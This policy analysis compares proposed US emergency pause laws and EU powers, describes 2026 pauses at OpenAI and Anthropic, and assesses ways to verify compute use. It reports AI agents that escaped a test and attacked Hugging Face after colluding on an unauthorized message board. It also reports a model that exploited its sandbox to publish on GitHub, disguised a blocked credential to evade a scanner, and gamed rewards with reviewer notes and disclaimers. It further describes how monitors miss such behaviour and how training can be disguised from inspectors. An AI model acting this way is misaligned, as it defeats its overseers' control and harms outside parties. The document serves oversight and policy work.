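The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer in the example plans to stop at exactly 10²⁶ operations, so the Act would never cover its model, whatever the model did. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it, so the emergency power would not keep up with more efficient training.

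The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilization, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the developer would pass in the last stage of its run. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more compute, so the threshold in FLOP rises. The Department could correct for this when it updates its definitions, which it would have to do every year.

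The operator must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that builds a powerful model and keeps it to itself would therefore be exempt, although the danger may first appear during internal use.

### How an order would proceed

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary can skip this step and explain why in writing. The order would then run as follows:

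1. On day 0 the developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of the risk.
2. By day 10 the developer may ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary decides within 30 days of receiving the request, so by day 40 at the latest. The Commerce Department has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. On day 45 at the latest the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has made a full written finding and issued a final order.
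5. A final order lasts 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary has to make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, and no court can review the order until it is final, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore be paused for six weeks before a judge looks at the evidence. This makes the order hard to delay, but it also adds to fears that a government could abuse the power.

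The Kill Switch Act is faster but has no provision for ending an order. Orders don't expire, so one could last until the Department withdraws it or a court intervenes. A company has 48 hours to ask the Department to reconsider, and the Department has five days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill doesn't specify what standard the judges should apply.

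One practical advantage of the Kill Switch Act is that companies would have to build and maintain the means of shutting their systems down. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to order a stop but doesn't require anyone to prepare for one. However, the Kill Switch Act doesn't treat a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a shutdown mechanism could be broken for weeks, including during an emergency, without the company violating the Act.

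The fines may be too low to deter the largest companies. If a pause costs a developer $50 million a day, it would be cheaper to keep working and pay the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million. Both that bill and the FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General go to court to enforce an order, but only the FRONTIER Act would allow prison sentences for executives, which are probably a stronger deterrent than fines.

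The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it, so a company could argue that an order from Homeland Security was unenforceable, at least if the order relied on a future danger and not just on the incident. Adding a sentence to the Kill Switch Act that expressly refers to section 8 would fix this.

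### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January, and that he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House afterwards. If there is no vote by then, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican coauthor. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It is unclear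 whether she will change the emergency powers.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. The law itself would start the pause, with no incident or finding required. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

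### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act already allows something similar to an emergency pause. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures against a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". These measures are worded as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

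These powers mostly concern models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so the Commission has no clear power to halt the training of an unreleased model. Once a model is on the market, the Commission could perhaps ask for safeguards that affect its further training, because the developer's duty to reduce systemic risks includes risks from development.

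It is unclear whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. One of the Act's introductory recitals exempts models used purely for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer that uses an unreleased model to do AI research could cite the exemption, and the Commission could respond that the model poses systemic risk. Even if the Commission won that argument, withdrawing the model from the market wouldn't stop its developer from running it.

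### The breach at Hugging Face

The breach that preceded both American bills is a good test of them. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. The platform disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

The agents were taking part in an internal test of their hacking abilities. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reports that at least one of the models was unreleased and that OpenAI said the test prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation". The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the agents broke out of their controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction.

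METR investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The breach apparently caused far less harm than either bill describes. Neither OpenAI nor METR is known to have reported any deaths, or damage close to $100 million, let alone $1 billion. But both bills allow an order even without such harm.

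Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could point to an autonomous cyberattack and to agents that had evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the bill's list. Showing a risk of more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident would be harder. A fall in share prices wouldn't count, because the bill excludes losses in equity value. The Secretary might argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could do far more damage to a bank or a power company. That might be enough for a provisional order, especially in the first days, when nobody knew what else the agents had done. Once OpenAI had contained them, the risk would be hard to call imminent. The Act has no exception for tests here and covers internal use, so it wouldn't matter that the model was unreleased.

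Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the breach looks like a loss-of-control scenario, since OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack another company. But an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could say the whole episode took place during a structured test and was therefore exempt.

The Department could answer that anything outside OpenAI's controlled environment was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. This is the more sensible reading, because the exception presumably exists so that companies can provoke bad behavior in private without having to report it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could side with OpenAI.

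The bill also may not cover unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the text can also mean that once the models a company sells bring it under the law, its unreleased models are covered too. If the narrower reading is right, the Department could have done nothing about the unreleased model involved in the breach.

This poor fit may be due to timing. The sponsor's copy of the Kill Switch Act has a drafting date of 13 July, the last day of the attack, before either company had disclosed anything, so the drafters could hardly have had an escaped test in mind. They could fix this by stating that the exception ends when a system affects anyone outside the test, and that unreleased models count.

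Neither bill would have prevented the breach, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until at least a week after it happened. The Kill Switch Act would have given the company 15 days from then, until 4 August, to report it. An order could only have stopped OpenAI from running the same models again, and the company later paused some of its work voluntarily. Better monitoring inside the company might have helped more. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

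### What a false alarm costs

An authority that stops a dangerous model early will sometimes stop a harmless one. Suppose a pause costs $50 million a day and lasts 45 days, the longest that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can run. The total is $2.25 billion. If the pause would prevent the harm entirely, it pays for itself only when:

probability of harm × size of harm > $2.25 billion

On cost alone, a $1 billion harm does not justify this pause, even if the harm is certain. A $10 billion harm justifies it if the probability is above 22.5%, and a $100 billion harm does if the probability is above 2.25%.

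The FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage is $1 billion, so the Secretary could order a pause that costs more than twice the damage it prevents. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to compare the two, but it allows narrower orders. An order that stopped only the model's work on hacking, at a cost of $5 million a day, would cost $225 million over 45 days. That cost would be justified if the order had more than a 22.5% chance of preventing $1 billion in harm.

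The calculation omits the value of lives, among other things. If it included them at the regulators' price of $10 million each, 50 deaths would add only $500 million. Many people would object to weighing those deaths against a company's revenue at all. The formula hardly makes sense for a disaster that could kill most of humanity, because nobody could make up for the loss afterwards.

A pause may also prevent only part of the harm. If it halves the damage, the probability of a $100 billion harm required to justify the pause doubles to 4.5%. If the weights have already leaked, stopping the developer may achieve very little.

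A pause can harm people other than the developer. A hospital, for example, could lose a model it relies on. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this. When the Department writes its rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version of the system.

An official who always ordered a pause at a probability of 2.25% would respond to about 43 false alarms for every real danger. Those 43 pauses would cost nearly $97 billion, which is still less than the $100 billion harm. But Congress would probably take the power away long before the 43rd, and companies might stop reporting incidents that could lead to another pause. The official's estimates would also be much rougher than the formula suggests, since experts who agree on all the facts could easily put the same risk at 1% or 10%.

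The calculation also assumes that nobody learns anything during the 45 days. Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, the possible harm is $10 billion, and investigators can recognize a false alarm within three days. A fixed pause of 45 days costs $2.25 billion to prevent an expected loss of $500 million, so it isn't worth it. If the authority lifts the pause as soon as investigators find that the alarm was false, the expected cost is much lower:

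- False alarm: 95% × 3 days × $50 million = $142.5 million
- Real danger: 5% × 45 days × $50 million = $112.5 million
- Total: $255 million

An authority that can lift a pause quickly is justified in ordering one on weaker evidence, even an alarm that would otherwise be insufficient.

Neither bill guarantees that a pause ordered on a false alarm will end quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that can show on day three that the alarm was false may have to wait another 14 days for an answer to its request to lift the order, and that wait would cost $700 million. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer would already have missed the 48-hour deadline to petition, so it would have to go to court or hope that the Department withdrew the order on its own.

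## How a pause is carried out and lifted

When someone orders a pause, data center staff have to carry it out. Suppose the order reaches the developer with 10,000 H100s while 7,000 of the chips are training a model with 100 billion weights and the other 3,000 are running 30,000 research agents. The staff could refuse new jobs, cut the electricity, or do something in between.

### Degrees of stopping

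The times in this table are rough estimates for a developer that cooperates and has prepared for a pause.

| Measure | What keeps running | How fast it works | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new jobs | Every job that has already started | At once for new jobs, but current ones may last months | Almost none |
| Throttle the chips | Everything, but slowly | Seconds to minutes | Almost none |
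| Cut tools and network access | Pretraining, and models that only write text | Minutes | Hours to weeks, if staff check each job first |
| Save and freeze the training run | Copies of the model on other chips | Minutes | Hours of work to restart |
| End inference | Pretraining | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to reload the model, but interrupted tasks may be lost |
| Power down | Copies in other buildings | Minutes | Hours or days, and the loss of some evidence |

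Refusing new jobs makes sense when the danger lies in a planned project. It does nothing about the 30,000 agents.

Throttling works well against dangers that develop slowly. If the chips run at 1% of their normal speed, an agent that wrote 50 tokens a second writes one every two seconds, which practically ends its research. But a command that deletes a database may take only 20 tokens, which the agent would still finish in 40 seconds.

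Without tools, the agent could still write that command but couldn't run it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a measure of this kind that the company took right after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI stopped inference in its research clusters for all runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume.

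To freeze the training run, the staff save a checkpoint, a file from which training can continue later. It contains the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them. At 14 bytes per weight, a common figure, the file is 1.4 terabytes. If the developer saves one every hour, even a sudden stop loses at most an hour's work, worth $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Leaving the chips idle costs far more, about $336,000 a day.

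A frozen model keeps any bad behavior it has learned, so the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning and changed the training tasks. Losing three days would cost the developer in the example about $1 million. The developer would also need to know when the problem began and have a checkpoint from before then.

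Ending inference stops the agents and any reinforcement learning, while cutting the power stops everything in the building, including the monitoring. The weights survive on disk, but investigators lose any evidence that was only in the machines' memory. In an emergency, it would therefore usually be better to cut network access first, then copy the logs and save the training run before switching the machines off.

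Cutting the power may also fail to stop an AI system completely, because the most capable systems run across many computers and have no single off switch, as Axios points out. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

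### Customers and copies elsewhere

Suppose a customer uses the developer's model to run a payroll, and the agent has paid 600 of 1,000 employees when the developer pauses the model. If nobody recorded which ones, restarting the agent could pay 600 people twice. The developer could avoid this by refusing new tasks and giving current ones ten minutes to finish, but a dangerous model would then run for ten minutes longer. It could also move customers to an older model, but that requires spare chips already loaded with that model, and it helps only if the older model doesn't have the same fault.

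A pause also has to reach copies of the weights outside the developer's data center. A cloud company that hosts the model for its customers can shut it down on request. A customer with a copy on its own machines may be obliged by contract to do the same. Nobody can recall stolen copies or copies the public has downloaded. Barnett and colleagues mention models that run only on particular hardware as a possible remedy, but rate the technology's readiness as low.

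Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", for governments that act only after a disaster. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then monitor AI chips worldwide. Depending on how well verification works by then, they might allow some verified workloads or switch the chips off completely. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

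Pausing a model also doesn't retract results it has already published. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. This did no obvious harm, but a working cyberattack published the same way would have stayed in circulation after the model was paused.

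### Automatic shutdown

Under the rules OpenAI described in August, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. After a serious alert, staff have another 30 minutes to check whether it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

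An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens in that hour, and 30,000 agents produce 5.4 billion. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, so the developer in the example would need the equivalent of another 600 H100s to monitor its agents.

In OpenAI's own account, people carry out the pause after the second half hour, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. As of September, the automatic stops applied to single tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new monitors for customers' use of GPT-6 Astra would automatically stop activity that might be unauthorized. A user of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might have to review the action before the model continues. If a customer's own software is using the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate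 work, especially long tasks.

Asking the user makes sense when the model has gone beyond what the user wanted, but not when the user is trying to misuse the model. OpenAI has separate safeguards for that case.

When Anthropic's monitor for tests of its unreleased models detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

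A monitor that checks only single actions can miss a harmful plan. When a security scanner blocked OpenAI's long-horizon model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while its program was running. Each step could look harmless on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

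OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. False alarms limit how many agents such a system should stop at once. If the 30,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one task in 10,000, it raises 30 false alarms a day. Stopping one agent for an hour after each alarm would lose 30 of the agents' 720,000 daily working hours, while stopping all of them would leave hardly any time to work.

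Stopping one agent isn't enough when agents cooperate, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face. A sensible rule would first stop the agent that triggered the alarm, then automatically stop its whole group if several alarms came within a few minutes.

An automatic shutdown can respond only to what its monitors detect. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

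### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work several times in 2026. In each of the following cases, the company itself decided to stop. These are OpenAI's pauses:

| | Long-horizon model | Summer pauses | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model got around its sandbox and other restrictions | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error |
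| Decision-maker | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stopped | Internal use of the model | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and risky tool use in research | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What continued | Not published | Smaller training runs, other research and work on products | Security tests using AI agents |
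| Length | Not published, but over several weeks before 20 July | Two weeks for the main pause; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Condition for restart | Better alignment, new tests and monitoring of whole sessions | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements | Repair of the flaws found in security tests |
| Outside check before restart | None known | None known | None known |

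Anthropic's pauses started before the summer with a freeze on changes to its reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a task and the simulated computer on which the model practices it.

| | April freeze | Summer pauses | Pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could fix them | Models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment |
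| Decision-maker | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What stopped | Changes to environments used to train production models | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | The start of pretraining for the next model |
| What continued | Testing and repair of environments | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Releases of other models |
| Length | About a month | Several weeks for reinforcement learning | At least six weeks, from November to January |
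| Condition for restart | Every repaired environment had to pass a new review | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Outside check before restart | None known | None known | None known |

Most of these pauses were narrow. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's work on customer products continued while its largest runs were on hold. Because the pauses were narrow, they cost less and customers noticed little, but they also provide little evidence about how a company would shut down a service that millions of people use.

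The pauses were still expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic's April freeze came during a spring when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped most work on new features.

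The government had no formal role in the decision to hold back Astra. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only one of these pauses that prevented a run from starting rather than interrupting work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October already listed a delay of "more than a month" among its risk factors, so investors could read about it before the public debate began. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company could still release models it had already trained, so the delay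 may cost it little revenue until the next model would have been ready.

### Who declares the danger over

In every completed pause, the company that wanted to resume work also decided that it was safe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts about their summer pauses don't name who approved the restarts. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so the public couldn't question the evidence beforehand.

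A company could at least give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for finishing the model on time. Anthropic's experience shows why it matters who may dismiss a warning. Its automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false and left the environments in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

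Evidence for a restart often comes from repeating the situation that went wrong. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which its long-horizon model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but a stricter reviewer might have counted it as a reason to wait. OpenAI also notes that a model doesn't necessarily attempt the same action in a replay, so good behavior may be partly chance.

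If the usual tests missed a problem the first time, passing them again is weak evidence that it has been fixed. In its assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

A restart test is more convincing if a model known to have the fault fails it. OpenAI built such a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This shows that the test can detect the behavior, but a model that recognized the trap would also pass.

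Before ending its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting it. It fixed the flaws and resumed training. These tests required running capable agents during the pause, so a pause order needs to exempt such tests under strict conditions.

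Repairing the known flaws doesn't show how many remain. One way to estimate this is to have two teams search independently. If one finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, with 4 in common, the estimated total is:

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together the teams have found 14 flaws, so an estimated 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same difficult flaws. An authority could require this estimate to fall below some level before letting the developer resume work.

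It is better to lift a pause when a set condition is met than on a fixed date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Anthropic took this approach with the teams it moved to security work in the spring. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's pretraining delay, by contrast, has a minimum length but no published exit criteria.

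A broader promise has the same problem. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. A company could state in advance which test result or incident would change its mind.

### Restarting in stages

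Several of the pauses ended in stages. In August, OpenAI first moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems and ran smaller training runs before restarting the largest one. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending a better monitor. During the April freeze, it had flagged more than 10% of its production environments and reinstated each one only after it was repaired.

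Restarting in stages limits the damage if the decision to restart was wrong, and it lets staff gather new evidence by watching the model do real work. The developer in the example could resume its frozen training run first and then let 300 of its 30,000 agents work with tools for a week. At ten tasks a day each, they would complete 21,000 tasks. If none of these included an escape attempt, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 7,000 tasks.

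All 30,000 agents together do 300,000 tasks a day, so a rate of 1 in 7,000 would mean about 43 attempts every day. A second week with 3,000 agents and no attempts would reduce the upper limit to about four a day. The developer would need about nine weeks at that scale without an attempt to bring it below one every two days. Few companies would wait that long, so a restart has to rely on monitors and sandboxes to stop any attempts that testing didn't rule out.

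## How outsiders verify that a pause is being observed

In the pauses of 2026, outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word that work had stopped. Rival governments would want better evidence before they held back their own developers. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of getting it into three sub-problems:

- Known sites must obey the agreement.
- New chips must go to monitored sites.
- Inspectors must find the chips that nobody has declared.

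All three need a solution, because perfect monitoring of declared data centers achieves little if a state keeps another 10,000 chips hidden in a warehouse. Most proposals concentrate on the declared sites. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, those of Aguirre and of Al Ramiah and colleagues include no method for finding hidden chips.

### Checking that chips are off

A complete pause is the easiest kind to verify. Staff switch off the chips, and inspectors seal the racks and install cameras and a power meter. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts when running, so a restart would show on the meter immediately. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the fallback that makes known sites manageable. If no other check is convincing, someone can cut the power to a whole building from a single point.

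A partial pause is harder to verify. If half the site keeps serving customers and draws 5 megawatts, a meter accurate to 1% could miss 50 kilowatts, enough for about 50 H100s. Those chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which may be tolerable. But customers' demand varies by much more than 1% during a day, so far more chips could train undetected if outsiders checked only total power use.

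Inspectors also have to watch the equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends cameras to show whether anyone moves or tampers with the chips or the monitoring devices. It also borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear plants. A similar check of a data center could rule out hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

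Six of the eight plans include inspections at short notice, which are less likely to catch short violations than long ones. If inspectors pick their days at random and come once a month on average, they have a 63% chance of arriving during a 29-day training run but only a 10% chance of arriving during a three-day one. Catching short violations requires instruments or inspectors that stay on site. The MIRI draft starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

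### Telling inference from training

Suppose a pause bans training but allows inference, and a developer declares that all 10,000 of its H100s are serving customers. Inspectors want to know whether the chips are training a model instead.

During training, all the chips calculate together and then exchange their results about once a second, and the whole site's power use drops during each exchange. Inference doesn't produce these regular drops, because customers' requests start and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the drops in readings from a single meter outside the operator's control, which has to take only two readings a second. Using five minutes of readings, the program recognized at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of inference samples.

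In the example, inspectors could proceed like this:

1. They divide two hours of readings into 24 samples. If the site is training, the program flags about 23 of them. If it is serving customers, the program usually flags none. An honest site would still cause about three alarms a day, so inspectors should react to a run of alarms and ignore single ones.
2. They ask the developer to explain the alarms. There may be an innocent reason, since other work with a regular cycle also triggers the program.
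3. They select some of the customer requests that the developer says it processed at the time, and repeat them on other chips.
4. If the outputs don't match, or the developer has no records, they inspect the site.

The third step requires the developer to record the model's inputs, its outputs and the weights it used. If the developer invented requests to hide that chips were training, the outputs will differ from the recorded ones when inspectors rerun those requests. If 5% of the records are false, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are false, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance.

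Inspectors can check a request by recalculating only part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the operator divides the model into blocks of layers and stores the numbers that enter and leave each block, along with digital fingerprints of them. The checker picks a block, recalculates it and compares the result with the stored numbers. The method is meant for customers who don't trust their AI provider, but inspectors could use it too.

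Inspectors can't find work that the developer left out of its records by repeating the declared work, so they also have to check that the declared requests account for the chips' time. If the records account for 95% of the time on a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s, the missing 5% is equivalent to 500 H100s, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. This gap would be hard to notice because chips that run inference spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

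*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another approach, in which devices record all network traffic into and out of a data center so that a separate verification cluster can replay it later. The devices wouldn't directly prevent hidden training, but they would make it difficult for the developer to move the finished model elsewhere.

### If the developer disguises its training

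Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked against the program. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, this method required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the developer's chips would take between eight and fifteen weeks instead of four, which gives inspectors more time. However, all the power readings came from a simulation, so the program still needs to be tested on a real data center.

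Sensors closer to the chips provide more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that detects training from readings Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. These readings reveal neither the weights nor the data. The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult disguised workloads. A cloud company could use it today to check on its customers, but a government checking on the owner of a data center would first need hardware that stops the owner from falsifying the readings, because they pass through the owner's machines.

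A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable could help outsiders detect training during a pause. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, so the program needed no examples of forbidden training. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting.

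The operator could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. If it secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the program may later accept training as normal. Inspectors can test the program by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording. It would be safer for inspectors to control the machine while they record.

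### How soon the checks could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly.

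The time needed to set up verification depends mainly on whether the equipment goes inside or outside the chips. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips, such as network monitors, in perhaps several months. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years and require chipmakers to cooperate. A rival state could also never be sure that such a mechanism had no secret second purpose, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chips can use older technology, which both sides can inspect or manufacture together.

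Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### New chips

A chip registry would help inspectors track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten would also normally forbid sales outside monitored data centers and stop production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. As a last resort, governments could halt all chip production.

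Small losses would still add up. If factories made 10 million chips a year and inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, a smuggler could collect 10,000 annually. But a falling compute limit doesn't make individual chips harder to track. As the limit fell, simpler chips would eventually become dangerous, and a state might be able to build a secret factory to make them. Even that factory would be larger and easier to find than a data center that used its chips.

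### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters the size of the one in the example.

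Outsiders can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

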